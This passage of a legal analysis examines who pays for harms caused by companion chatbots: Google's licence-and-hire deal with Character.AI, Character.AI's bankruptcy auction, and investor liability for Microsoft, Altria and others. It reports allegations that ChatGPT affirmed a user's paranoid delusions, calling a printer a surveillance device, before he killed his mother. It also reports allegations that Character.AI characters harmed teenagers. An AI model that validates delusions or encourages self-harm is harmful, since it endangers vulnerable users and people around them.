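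A licence-and-hire deal transfers even less from the seller than an asset purchase. Google licensed a model that Character Technologies still owned and hired people who were free to leave, and a new employer does not take on the old employer's liabilities. The deal came after Sewell's death and could not have contributed to it. Google can still be liable for its own conduct before the deal, which was the basis of Garcia's component-part and aiding-and-abetting claims.

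### When a buyer inherits the seller's debts

Successor liability is the set of exceptions under which a buyer of assets must pay the seller's debts. The California Supreme Court listed the four traditional exceptions in *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977): the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the deal was really a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the seller transferred the assets fraudulently to escape its debts. These exceptions fit Google poorly, partly because it bought hardly any assets.

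No public evidence suggests that Google agreed, expressly or implicitly, to take on Character.AI's debts, but the contract is not public. A claimant would want to read it, especially for any promise to cover the founders' legal costs, although such a promise would indemnify only those two people and would not make Google responsible for the company's debts to victims. Google's participation in the January 2026 settlement does not amount to an assumption of debts either, since defendants often settle claims they deny.

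To decide whether a deal was a de facto merger, courts look at whether the seller's shareholders became shareholders of the buyer, whether the buyer carried on the same business and whether the seller promptly dissolved. A claimant could point out that Google hired the leaders and the research team and that its money paid off the investors. But the investors reportedly received cash rather than Google stock, Google did not run the app, and Character Technologies stayed in business for another two years.

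The mere-continuation exception targets owners who move a business into a new company and leave the debts in the old one. Under *Ray*, a claimant must show that the two companies shared officers, directors or shareholders, or that the buyer did not pay an adequate price that was available to the seller's unsecured creditors. A claimant could rely on the second test, because although Google paid a very high price, little of it was available to people with injury claims if nearly all of it went to shareholders. Google would reply that it was a huge company long before Character Technologies existed and continued only its own business. It could also cite *Franklin v. USX Corp.* (2001), in which the California Court of Appeal refused to treat a buyer that had paid adequate cash as a continuation of the seller.

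To use the fraud exception, a claimant would have to show that the parties designed the deal to avoid paying victims. Nobody has shown that Google or the founders knew in August 2024 that a claim was coming, although the timing looks bad because a child had died five months earlier. They also had an obvious reason for the structure that was unconnected with victims. According to the newsletter, Google wanted to avoid a long antitrust review that might have blocked a full acquisition. Microsoft and Amazon had just made similarly structured deals with startups that faced no comparable claims over deaths.

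*Ray* also created a fifth exception, the product-line rule. Herbert Ray fell from a defective ladder whose manufacturer had sold its plant, stock, trade name and goodwill and then dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders under the same name with the same staff. None of the four traditional exceptions applied, but the court held the buyer strictly liable for three reasons: the sale had virtually destroyed Ray's remedy against the original manufacturer, the buyer could spread the cost as the manufacturer had done, and it was fair for a firm that enjoyed the goodwill to bear the burden that came with it.

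Only the second reason, the ability to spread a cost, clearly applies to Google. Google did not run Character.AI or trade on its name, and anyone hurt by the app could still sue the company that ran it. The rule fits whoever takes over the platform after the bankruptcy much better, although that buyer will rely on a court order that the assets come free of old claims. Many states reject the rule. Florida's supreme court did so in *Bernard v. Kee Manufacturing Co.* (1982), so Garcia would have had trouble using it in Orlando.

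### Could creditors get the money back?

The law on fraudulent transfers, which many states now call voidable transactions, covers payments that left a debtor unable to pay its creditors. People with injury claims count as creditors even before they win in court. One version of the claim requires that the debtor made the transfer with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. The other requires no bad intent, but the debtor must have received less than reasonably equivalent value and must have been insolvent at the time, or have become insolvent or dangerously short of capital as a result.

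A claim of the second kind against Google would probably fail at the first step, because Character.AI seems to have received far more than the licence was worth. *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) calls Google's licensing rights "effectively worthless". This is a blogger's judgment made two years after the deal, but the auction gives it some support. Disney won with a bid of $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, plus some of its legal claims. Google seems to have paid mainly for people. Employees are not property that creditors could have seized, so this body of law does not cover the most valuable thing Character.AI lost.

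The payments to shareholders are more vulnerable to challenge. Suppose Google paid Character Technologies 2.7 billion dollars and the company spent 2.5 billion of it buying back shares. A company's own shares are worth nothing to its creditors once it has bought them back, so a claimant could easily meet the value test. If Google instead paid the investors directly, they could argue that the money never belonged to the company, and a claimant would have to persuade a court to treat the whole arrangement as a single transaction.

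The claimant would still have to prove that the buyout left the company insolvent or short of capital, and the evidence on that is mixed. The company had lost its founders, and its income did not cover its costs. According to the newsletter, everyone its writer had talked to thought the company probably wouldn't last. But it operated for two more years. Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that in the summer of 2025 its executives were discussing new funding at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Investors don't usually discuss such a valuation for an insolvent company, though the talks don't prove that anyone would have invested at that price.

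Some of the deal payments may also be too old to challenge. The federal Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company's estate challenge transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy petition. Character Technologies filed on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), ten weeks too late to reach a payment made on the day of the deal. The estate can also use state law, which usually goes back four years. But section 546(e) of the Code protects many payments for shares when the money passes through a bank, and its only exception is for intentional fraud under the two-year federal rule. If the payments to investors qualify for that protection and were made in August 2024, both routes may be closed. Later payments to employees fall within the two years, but a court would probably regard them as pay for work. Nothing public suggests that anyone chose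 the filing date to prevent these challenges.

### Similar deals and how competition authorities saw them

Google's deal followed two similar ones, and large companies have used the same structure since. In each deal in the table, the startup licensed its technology but kept ownership of it. The prices are as reported.

| Deal | Price | Who moved | What happened to the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
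| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and most of the staff | Turned to selling AI to businesses |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not disclosed | Several co-founders and part of the team | Carried on with a much smaller team |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 researchers | Ran the app until its bankruptcy in October 2026 |
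| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | Another startup, Cognition, bought it within days |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff | Kept its cloud service under a new chief executive |

Inflection is the closest parallel to Character.AI because its main product, Pi, was a chatbot designed as a supportive companion. Windsurf made a coding tool and Groq made chips, so neither was likely to leave behind many personal injury claims. A license-and-hire deal hurts victims most when the startup's product can injure people and the harm takes months or years to become known.

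In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection was a merger under British competition law. It reasoned that a team and its know-how, together with a licence to what the team had built, could count as an "enterprise" that had passed to Microsoft. The authority then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. The European Commission also regarded the arrangement as a merger in substance, but dropped the matter when member states withdrew their referral requests. In the United States, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of the Character.AI deal, which Fortune (2025) linked to wider concern that partnerships with startups give the largest technology companies an unfair advantage.

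The British decision would do little to help a claimant prove that hiring a team and licensing its model amounts to buying the business. Competition authorities ask whether a deal will change who controls a competitor, while successor liability concerns who pays for what the seller has already done. Merger control often covers ordinary asset purchases, even though the seller keeps its debts in most of them. An antitrust investigation might still help claimants indirectly if it uncovered documents about why the parties chose this structure and where the money went.

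### The case for these deals

Without Google's money, Character.AI might have collapsed in 2024. Instead, its investors made a profit, the staff who stayed kept their jobs and received cash for their shares, and users kept an app that many were attached to. Such payments also encourage people to invest in later startups. Fortune (2024) described Big Tech as a refuge for startup founders when it was doubtful whether companies that train foundation models could ever make money.

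There is also a good argument for not making a buyer take on unknown claims. In August 2024 nobody could have known how many users Character.AI had harmed or what juries would award them. If hiring 30 researchers had meant taking on all of those claims, Google might have offered much less or refused the deal, and the victims would have been left with claims against a company that failed sooner. It would also be odd to make an employer pay for all the harm caused by its new employees' previous company.

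This argument holds only if some of the money stays where victims can reach it. An ordinary asset sale is supposed to leave the seller with cash in place of the assets, but in this deal most of the cash seems to have gone straight to the owners. If the parties had set aside 5 percent of the price for claims, the fund would have held $135 million, more than twice what the company sold for at auction. Shareholders would still have made a large profit, and Google would have taken on no unknown debts.

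Siegler doubts that even Google did well out of the deal. The main purpose was to bring back Shazeer, who left for OpenAI less than two years later. In Siegler's view, Google "gutted" Character.AI, which then had to handle its safety problems without its best people. He concedes that the problems began before the deal, which makes it hard to blame the deal for them.

### The founders' personal exposure

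The founders are attractive defendants because they received large sums and the legal basis for suing them is simple. Company officers are generally liable for wrongs they personally committed or directed, even if they acted for the company. The claimant has to prove what each founder did.

Garcia sought to pierce the corporate veil, arguing that the founders were the company's alter egos, only to bring them before a Florida court. She conceded that the court had no ordinary jurisdiction over the two Californians. The test Conway applied requires more than owning and controlling a company's shares. The shareholder must have dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no independent existence, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and injured the claimant by doing so.

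Garcia's best facts concerned the first two parts of the test. She alleged that the founders had written much of the model's code themselves, and that getting around Google's safety procedures was also meant to protect Google's brand. But Character Technologies had outside investors and a staff of well over a hundred, which makes it hard to argue that the company had no independent existence. The newsletter reported that staff from Andreessen Horowitz had essentially run significant portions of the company. That would help the founders answer the charge of total control, though it would be awkward for the investor. Garcia settled before any court decided the point. Even if she had won on it, she could not have pierced the veil to reach Google, because Google held a convertible note and was not a shareholder.

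On 8 January 2026, the day after a filing revealed Garcia's settlement, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google, in state court. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges unfair and deceptive practices that endangered children. The state does not have to prove how a particular child was harmed, because this is a state enforcement action.

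Coleman seeks to hold the founders liable in both ways. He alleges that each of them personally designed and coded a substantial part of the model and directed the company's conduct, and also that they and the company were alter egos and a single enterprise. The claim of personal involvement looks stronger, partly because of what Shazeer said in an April 2023 interview. He suggested that large companies worry about launching products that "can say anything" and said the plan for Character.AI was to "launch as fast as we can". Coleman also alleges that the founders released the app in September 2022 without finishing the safety work they had endorsed in a paper on LaMDA seven months earlier.

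One part of the complaint's timeline is inconsistent. Coleman says that Google decided against releasing LaMDA after an engineer there publicly claimed in June 2022 that it was sentient, and that the founders left Google despite knowing of these concerns. But they had left in November 2021, as the complaint's own founding date for Character.AI implies. They could have followed the controversy from outside before launching their app, which would be some evidence of what they knew, but weaker evidence than internal warnings they received as employees.

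Garcia used Google's caution about LaMDA as evidence that Google knew the technology was dangerous and helped to spread it anyway. In Coleman's account, Google held the technology back and the founders ignored the danger. A consumer protection claim against Google may also be harder to make, since it did not market Character.AI to families in Kentucky. Coleman's complaint mentions Google's 2024 licence mainly as a sign that Character Technologies might earn money from similar agreements in future. Nine months after he sued, Character Technologies was bankrupt, leaving the founders as the only defendants in his case likely to have substantial money.

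## Character.AI's bankruptcy: claims against an app builder that cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells what it owns, and Character Technologies chose to sell. The auction took place on 1 December, but as of 6 December Judge Brendan Shannon had not approved the results. People with injury claims against the company will have to share the proceeds with its other creditors, and there almost certainly won't be enough for everyone.

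### Why the company ran out of money

The chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the fullest account in a sworn declaration, which Rijo described in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). The company took in $5.3 million in August 2026, slightly more than half of it from subscriptions and the rest from advertising. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Computing was Character.AI's largest cost. The company spent $13.8 million a month on it in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to figures from the declaration in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It cut the bill further by renting cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models instead of training its own, but still spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $19.7 million on staff.

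It is hard to blame the lawsuits alone for the company's losses. Computing cost an average of about $7 million a month in 2026, more than the company's revenue in its best month, and staff cost another $2.5 million. If August was typical, everything else, from marketing to lawyers, cost roughly $4 million a month. Even if all of that was legal fees, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month without them.

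The company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Adams cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But the company also acknowledged that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, as Koebler reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

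Litigation probably hurt the company by making its losses harder to finance. A company that is losing money depends on new investment, and according to Adams, lawsuits and regulators frightened investors away. That is plausible, though the funding talks of summer 2025 took place after Judge Conway had let Garcia's case proceed. Safety measures may also have reduced revenue. From October 2025 the company phased out open-ended chats for users under 18, a highly visible part of its audience.

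### How a lawsuit becomes a creditor's claim

Suppose a family sued Character Technologies, its founders and a model supplier in the summer of 2026 over a teenager's death. The bankruptcy filing immediately freezes the case against the company, under a rule called the automatic stay. The rule prevents the creditors who sue fastest from taking all the company's assets before others can collect. The case against the founders and the supplier can normally continue, but a judge may freeze it too if it is in effect a case against the company, for instance because the company has promised to cover the founders' losses.

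The stay has an exception for governments enforcing safety and consumer protection laws, so Kentucky can continue its case against Character Technologies, seek orders about how the app treats children and ask a court to set a penalty. But it has to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy, alongside the other creditors.

The family must file its death or injury claim in the bankruptcy by a deadline. If the company disputes the claim, the bankruptcy judge cannot decide its value for the purpose of payment. Congress reserved that decision for the federal district courts, where the family can still have a jury. Most such claims settle, and bankruptcies with many victims often pay them from a trust on a fixed scale. The process can take years, but Character Technologies expects to complete its sale about eleven weeks after filing for bankruptcy.

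The law then ranks the creditors. Lenders with collateral come first, up to the collateral's value. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, including the fees of lawyers and investment bankers and the bills of suppliers that keep the app running. Some wages and taxes follow. Ordinary unsecured creditors then share what remains in proportion to their claims. In a liquidation, punitive damages and most government penalties rank behind those creditors. Shareholders come last.

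A bereaved family is an ordinary unsecured creditor, ranking equally with an unpaid advertising agency. The Bankruptcy Code gives priority to people injured by drunk drivers, but not to people injured by defective products. Google, as a supplier, is among Character Technologies' largest creditors. It would rank equally with the family for any unsecured bills from before the filing, and ahead of the family for any computing it supplies during the case. Unlike an injured child, a supplier can also protect itself by demanding payment in advance.

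Liability insurance could matter more than the family's rank among creditors. The policy belongs to the bankrupt company, but the insurer's payment for an injury normally goes to the injured person, so other creditors get no share of it. Judges often lift the stay to let a family sue for up to the policy limit. But one limit may have to cover many claims, and some policies deduct the cost of defending lawsuits from it. Character Technologies had settled five cases by January 2026, and those settlements may have used up part of its cover.

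Families that settled could also lose money. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Garcia's case ended only in October 2026, the month of the bankruptcy filing. If Character Technologies still owed a family money under a settlement on 12 October, that family became an unsecured creditor for the balance. If the company had paid from its own funds in the previous 90 days, the bankruptcy estate might be able to recover the payment for all creditors. Money from an insurer or Google would generally be safer.

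### The auction

The company sold its assets in two parts. The first consisted of a perpetual licence and certain legal claims. Disney made the opening bid of $20 million for it, and nobody outbid Disney.

The second part was the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid, offering $10 million in cash and agreeing to take on some of the company's debts. Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character Technologies chose it. The company tried to keep the backer's name secret, but Shannon made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

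Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that the company valued at "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The remaining $7 million or so may be mostly debts the buyer will take over. That would help the creditors who are owed the debts the buyer chooses, but would help the rest only by leaving fewer people to share the cash.

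If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales will bring in $44.7 million. Character Technologies had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its debts could be much higher, because nobody knows how many injury claims will be filed or what they are worth.

Suppose 20 million dollars of the cash goes to secured lenders, bankruptcy costs, wages and taxes, leaving about 25 million. If ordinary business creditors are owed 50 million and injured people another 50 million, both groups receive 25 cents on the dollar, and a family with a 10 million dollar award gets 2.5 million. These amounts are invented, but in a real bankruptcy each new injury claim also reduces the payment on all the others.

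Disney is combining a licence with hiring, as Google did in 2024. Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, according to Harrison Dupré, and it had already hired the chief executive before the bankruptcy filing, according to Rijo. But this time the money goes to the bankruptcy estate under a judge's supervision, so shareholders can't take it ahead of creditors.

The legal claims that Disney is buying matter for the same reason. The company's announcement does not identify them. Buyers often acquire claims against the employees they are hiring, so that nobody can sue those employees on the old company's behalf. Victims would lose little if Disney bought only those claims. But if it also bought claims over the 2024 payments to shareholders, creditors would lose a possible source of money in exchange for a share of Disney's $20 million.

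### What a sale "free and clear" does to claims

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a judge approve a sale free and clear of other people's interests in the property. Creditors can then claim against the sale money but not against the buyer. The rule clearly covers a mortgage on a building, but it is less clear that it covers an injury claim, since a person harmed by a chatbot has no ownership stake in the chatbot.

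The federal appeals court whose decisions bind Delaware's federal courts held in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003) that American Airlines could buy TWA's assets in bankruptcy free of discrimination claims by TWA's employees, because those claims arose from the way TWA had run the business. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the employees could collect in full from American while other creditors of equal or higher rank had to share the sale proceeds. Shannon could apply the same reasoning to injury claims against Character Technologies.

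Buyers pay more for assets without unknown debts attached, and the higher price benefits every creditor, including injured people. But if the price is a small fraction of the claims, a victim might have recovered much more by suing a solvent successor. California's product-line rule sometimes allows such suits outside bankruptcy. The usual bankruptcy sale order would remove that option.

People who were harmed before the sale and know about their injuries can file a claim against Character Technologies and share the proceeds. They probably cannot sue Smirks and Pangs for what Character Technologies did.

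**People harmed after the sale** can sue the new owner for its own conduct, including its decision to keep offering a dangerous design, because Section 363 does not shield a buyer from liability for running a defective product. But the new owner is a company formed in November 2026, and its backer normally would not owe its debts. Unless the company has adequate capital or insurance, a family could win against it and again find too little money to collect. A condition requiring insurance would probably do more for future victims than the buyer's public commitment to high safety standards.

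**People harmed before the sale who do not yet know it** are in the most uncertain position. *In re Grossman's* (2010), decided by the same appeals court, involved a woman who bought home-improvement products containing asbestos in 1977 and became ill almost thirty years later, long after the retailer's bankruptcy. The court held that a bankruptcy claim can arise when a person is exposed to the product, even if the illness appears later. It added that a court can cancel such a claim only if the person received the notice and the chance to take part that the Constitution requires.

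The best-known example of inadequate notice is General Motors' 2009 sale of its business to a new company under section 363. In 2014 the new company recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch. Another federal appeals court held in 2016 that the old company knew or should have known about the fault and should have notified the owners directly. Because it had not, the sale order could not bar their claims against the new company.

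Character Technologies has about 163 million current and past users, according to a court filing that Rijo cites. Few would think of themselves as creditors. An email about the bankruptcy may go to an address that only a child uses, and the parents may not learn what the child discussed with a character until much later. State law often gives children extra years to sue, but the deadline for filing a bankruptcy claim can arrive within months. A family that misses it could argue that it never had proper notice, especially if the company had flagged the child as at risk. Even if that argument succeeds, the old company may have distributed all its money by then, leaving the family to pursue the buyer or the suppliers.

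### The states' objections

State attorneys general have led the opposition to the sale, mainly over privacy and child safety. In October, officials from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. The company's standard sale contract included none of them, as Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The contract offered the assets "as is" and specified that investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious problem with the business. Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules, but the states could still ask him to put safeguards in the order approving the sale.

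By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. It objected that the sale would transfer chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the states cited a privacy policy in which the company had told users it did not sell personal information. Hong noted in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) that the opening $10 million deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

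The Bankruptcy Code restricts sales that break such a promise. The judge can approve one only after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to review it, and only if nobody has shown that it would violate another law. The government appointed an ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, on 18 November.

Character Technologies answered on 2 December that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said adults' information would move with the platform so that they could keep using their accounts, but no accounts or associated data of users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs. The value of this substantial concession depends on how well the company can identify minors, since some children give a false age when they register.

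It also does not resolve the states' objection to the models. On 20 November they asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data, and any models trained on it, from the sale. Jones describes two earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission required companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data, including information about children. Character Technologies' answer covers children's accounts, but Smirks and Pangs would still receive the models. Removing them would reduce the price, perhaps drastically, and leave less money for creditors. The states' aim of preventing harm therefore conflicts to some extent with earlier victims' interest in a high price.

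Bot Mutiny reports that the data includes risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. Those scores and the chats could be the best evidence of who knew what if a family sues the founders or a supplier. Deleting children's data promptly would protect their privacy but might destroy evidence for a case their parents don't yet know they have. Shannon could resolve this conflict by ordering someone other than the buyer to keep the records under seal.

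The company scheduled the sale hearing for 3 and 4 December in its November notice, but later announced that the hearing had moved to 7 and 8 December. Shannon has not yet approved either sale. If both are approved, the company expects to close them around 31 December. If the Smirks and Pangs sale fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform.

### The suppliers as remaining defendants

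The bankruptcy does not protect Google or other suppliers from liability for their own conduct. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), a case about the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan could not cancel victims' claims against the company's owners without the victims' consent. A supplier to Character Technologies that contributes to a settlement fund therefore still needs each claimant's agreement, or a victory in court, to end the injury claims against it.

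If the app builder promised to indemnify a supplier, the promise becomes just another claim in the bankruptcy. The Bankruptcy Code also generally disallows a reimbursement claim by a firm that shares liability with the debtor while the claim is contingent, which usually means until the firm has paid the victim. Suppliers that want reliable protection need insurance, a deposit or a guarantee from a solvent company before they start supplying a persona app.

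The suppliers are attractive defendants partly because firms like them received so much of the app's money. By the declaration's figures, Character Technologies spent about $340 million on computing from January 2024 to August 2026, more than six times the announced value of both auction bids. But selling a service at its ordinary price does not make a firm liable. A family would still have to prove negligence or another ground for liability, and in a state with several liability, the jury would also have to assign much of the fault to the supplier.

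## Microsoft, Altria and the liability of investors and cloud providers

On 11 December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Greenwich, Connecticut, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself that August, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The estate alleges that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, approved the release of a new model in 2024 "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", as Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (2025). ChatGPT is a general assistant, not a persona app, but a court that accepts this claim could apply the same reasoning to an investor that approves the release of a companion chatbot.

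### What Microsoft allegedly approved

Soelberg believed people were watching him and trying to kill him. According to the complaint, described in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), ChatGPT told him that a blinking printer in his mother's home office was a surveillance device. When he said he suspected her of trying to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT allegedly treated this as part of an assassination plot. Adams never used ChatGPT, so she could not have heeded a warning or closed the app. The conversations Soelberg posted online do not discuss killing her, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest.

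The model was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The estate alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman overrode his safety team's objections. It says Microsoft is liable for a model that it "endorsed and helped bring to market" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). In the model's system card, which describes its risks and tests, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for "their partnership on safe deployment". This is some evidence that Microsoft's staff took part in safety work, but it does not show that Microsoft could have blocked the release or knew how much testing OpenAI had allegedly skipped.

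Rita Chesterton, a Pennsylvania woman who says ChatGPT contributed to a psychotic episode, sued OpenAI, Microsoft and ten unidentified investors in March 2026. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, held 27 percent of the company and had representatives on a joint safety board, according to *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026). The board's records could matter more than the size of Microsoft's stake, because they might show what its representatives knew and whether OpenAI needed their consent.

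The estate also has to deal with a gap of more than a year between the launch and the deaths, during which OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT. In April 2025, for example, it added a memory feature that Chesterton blames for the product's pull on her. If a later change caused the behaviour that harmed Adams, Microsoft's approval of the original model may have little to do with her death.

Most of the early claimants left Microsoft out. Seven suits that their lawyers asked a California judge to group together named only OpenAI companies and Altman. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 cases, including one brought by the Adams estate, which had opposed the move. He also paused attempts to have the complaints dismissed until a trial judge took over. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge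 maps path forward*, reports that by late July about two dozen suits were pending, lawyers expected 50 or more, and a judge was only beginning to plan the litigation. Whether the estate has a valid claim against Microsoft was apparently still undecided.

Microsoft declined to comment on Chesterton's suit and did not immediately respond to reporters about the Adams suit. It has answered similar allegations about its money and computers in the copyright cases over OpenAI's training data, but different legal rules apply in those cases.

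### Why shareholders usually owe nothing

Limited liability protects Microsoft as it protects any shareholder. Its purpose is to let people fund a business without watching everything it does. Piercing the corporate veil, which makes shareholders liable for a company's debts, would be hard to justify against Microsoft because it is a minority investor in OpenAI, which has its own management and many other backers.

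A claim is more likely to succeed if it shows that the investor itself did something wrong. In the leading case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which concerned the cost of cleaning up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan, the US Supreme Court held that a parent company does not become liable by appointing a subsidiary's directors, monitoring its results, supervising its budget or setting general policies, since owners normally do these things. But a parent that runs the polluting operation itself is liable for its own conduct. The justices sent the case back because one of the parent's employees, who held no position at the subsidiary, had played a conspicuous part in the plant's handling of toxic waste.

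*Bestfoods* interpreted a federal pollution law, but some state courts make a similar distinction in injury cases. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two men killed in a refinery fire blamed budget cuts that the parent company had imposed. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent can be liable if it specifically directs a budget strategy in disregard of safety and goes beyond an owner's normal control, but not merely for setting a budget. An investor that tells a persona app's maker to become profitable within a year is therefore fairly safe, while one that orders it to dismiss its moderators after seeing reports of suicidal users risks liability.

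An investor can also aid and abet a wrong. Money can be substantial assistance, but the investor must know about the wrong when providing it. It is therefore hard to base a claim on a first investment and easier to base one on a later investment. If a fund reads a report that an app's characters encourage children to harm themselves, and then pays for an advertising campaign aimed at children, a claimant has evidence of both knowledge and assistance.

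The estate might also rely on California's strict liability rules, which its language about benefiting from GPT-4o and helping to bring it to market seems to fit. In *Bay Summit Community Association v. Shell Oil* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that a firm outside the ordinary chain of sale can be strictly liable if it benefited directly from the product's sale, played a necessary part in bringing it to market and had substantial influence over how it was made or distributed.

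A minority shareholder can meet that test. In *Kasel v. Remington Arms* (1972), a shotgun shell made in Mexico exploded in a hunter's gun. Remington owned 40 percent of the manufacturer, licensed its brand to it and supplied technical help. The Court of Appeal held that strict liability could apply to Remington even though it had not made or sold the shell. The court's reasons included Remington's ownership stake, its name on the shell and its ability to influence the shell's quality. The case against Microsoft is weaker on branding, since ChatGPT is sold under OpenAI's name, but it might be comparable on influence if the safety board had real power to delay a release.

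### How Altria went beyond investing in JUUL

In December 2018 Altria, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of JUUL Labs, whose e-cigarettes had become popular with teenagers. The shares initially carried no votes because competition authorities had not cleared the deal. Altria nevertheless went on to do far more than provide money.

Altria agreed to give JUUL some of its shelf space, put JUUL advertising in cigarette packs, and help with distribution and regulatory applications. In September 2019 K.C. Crosthwaite, Altria's chief growth officer, became JUUL's chief executive. Joe Murillo, who had run regulatory affairs at Altria, took the same role at JUUL soon afterwards. In early 2020 Altria cut its services back to regulatory support.

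Thousands of users, school districts and local governments sued JUUL, and many of them also sued Altria. They said Altria had helped JUUL sell nicotine to young people and mislead the public and regulators about it. Altria's obvious defence was that JUUL had designed its product and attracted its teenage customers before Altria invested. That defence is good against someone who became addicted in 2017, but weaker against someone who first bought JUUL in 2019 at a shop where Altria had helped it get shelf space.

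Judge William Orrick, who oversaw the federal cases in San Francisco, dismissed the first version of the racketeering claims against Altria in October 2020 but allowed the claimants to rewrite them. In April 2021 he let the new version proceed. A racketeering claim requires the defendant to have taken some part in directing an enterprise's affairs, so owning shares in a company that commits fraud is not enough. Like the ruling in Garcia's case against Google, the 2021 decision addressed only the allegations.

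No jury decided the point either. JUUL settled with about 10,000 claimants in December 2022 for between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion, according to press reports. Altria went to trial against San Francisco's school district in April 2023. In May, before a verdict, it settled most of the cases against it nationwide, including that one, for $235 million. Minnesota also took both companies to trial, and they settled for $60.5 million.

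Altria's $235 million settlement was less than 2 percent of the $12.8 billion it had paid for its stake in JUUL. It lost far more on the investment itself. By the end of 2022 it valued the stake at $250 million, and in March 2023 it gave the shares back in exchange for rights to some of JUUL's technology. The prospect of losing the $12.8 billion, which limited liability never protected, would have been the main deterrent for a careful investor.

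The case shows that claimants can build a claim against an investor by proving what it supplied and which people it sent to the company. An AI investor may supply cloud credits, engineers, customers and introductions to regulators. According to the newsletter report, Andreessen Horowitz staff had run significant portions of Character.AI. If that is accurate, the fund would look more like Altria than like an ordinary shareholder. A claimant would still have to connect the staff's work to the harm, since some work, such as recruiting accountants, does not make a startup's characters dangerous.

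### Napster, Veoh and the investors that record companies sued

Two decades ago, record companies tried to hold investors liable for copying that music-sharing services had enabled but could not pay for. Napster went bankrupt in 2002. The venture firm Hummer Winblad had invested $13 million in it and installed a partner as chief executive, and the German media group Bertelsmann had lent it more than $80 million. The record companies alleged that the two firms had effectively run the service and kept it operating despite knowing about the infringement. In 2004 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the claims. Bertelsmann later settled without a finding of liability, paying $60 million to Universal, $110 million to Warner and $130 million to music publishers.

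In *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners* (2013), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of Universal's claims against three investment firms that had funded Veoh, a video-sharing site. The firms together held three of Veoh's five board seats. Universal conceded that funding alone was not enough to make them liable. The court distinguished the Napster case, in which the investors had allegedly exercised full operational control. It held that the three firms' combined majority did not amount to joint control because Universal had not alleged that they had agreed to act together.

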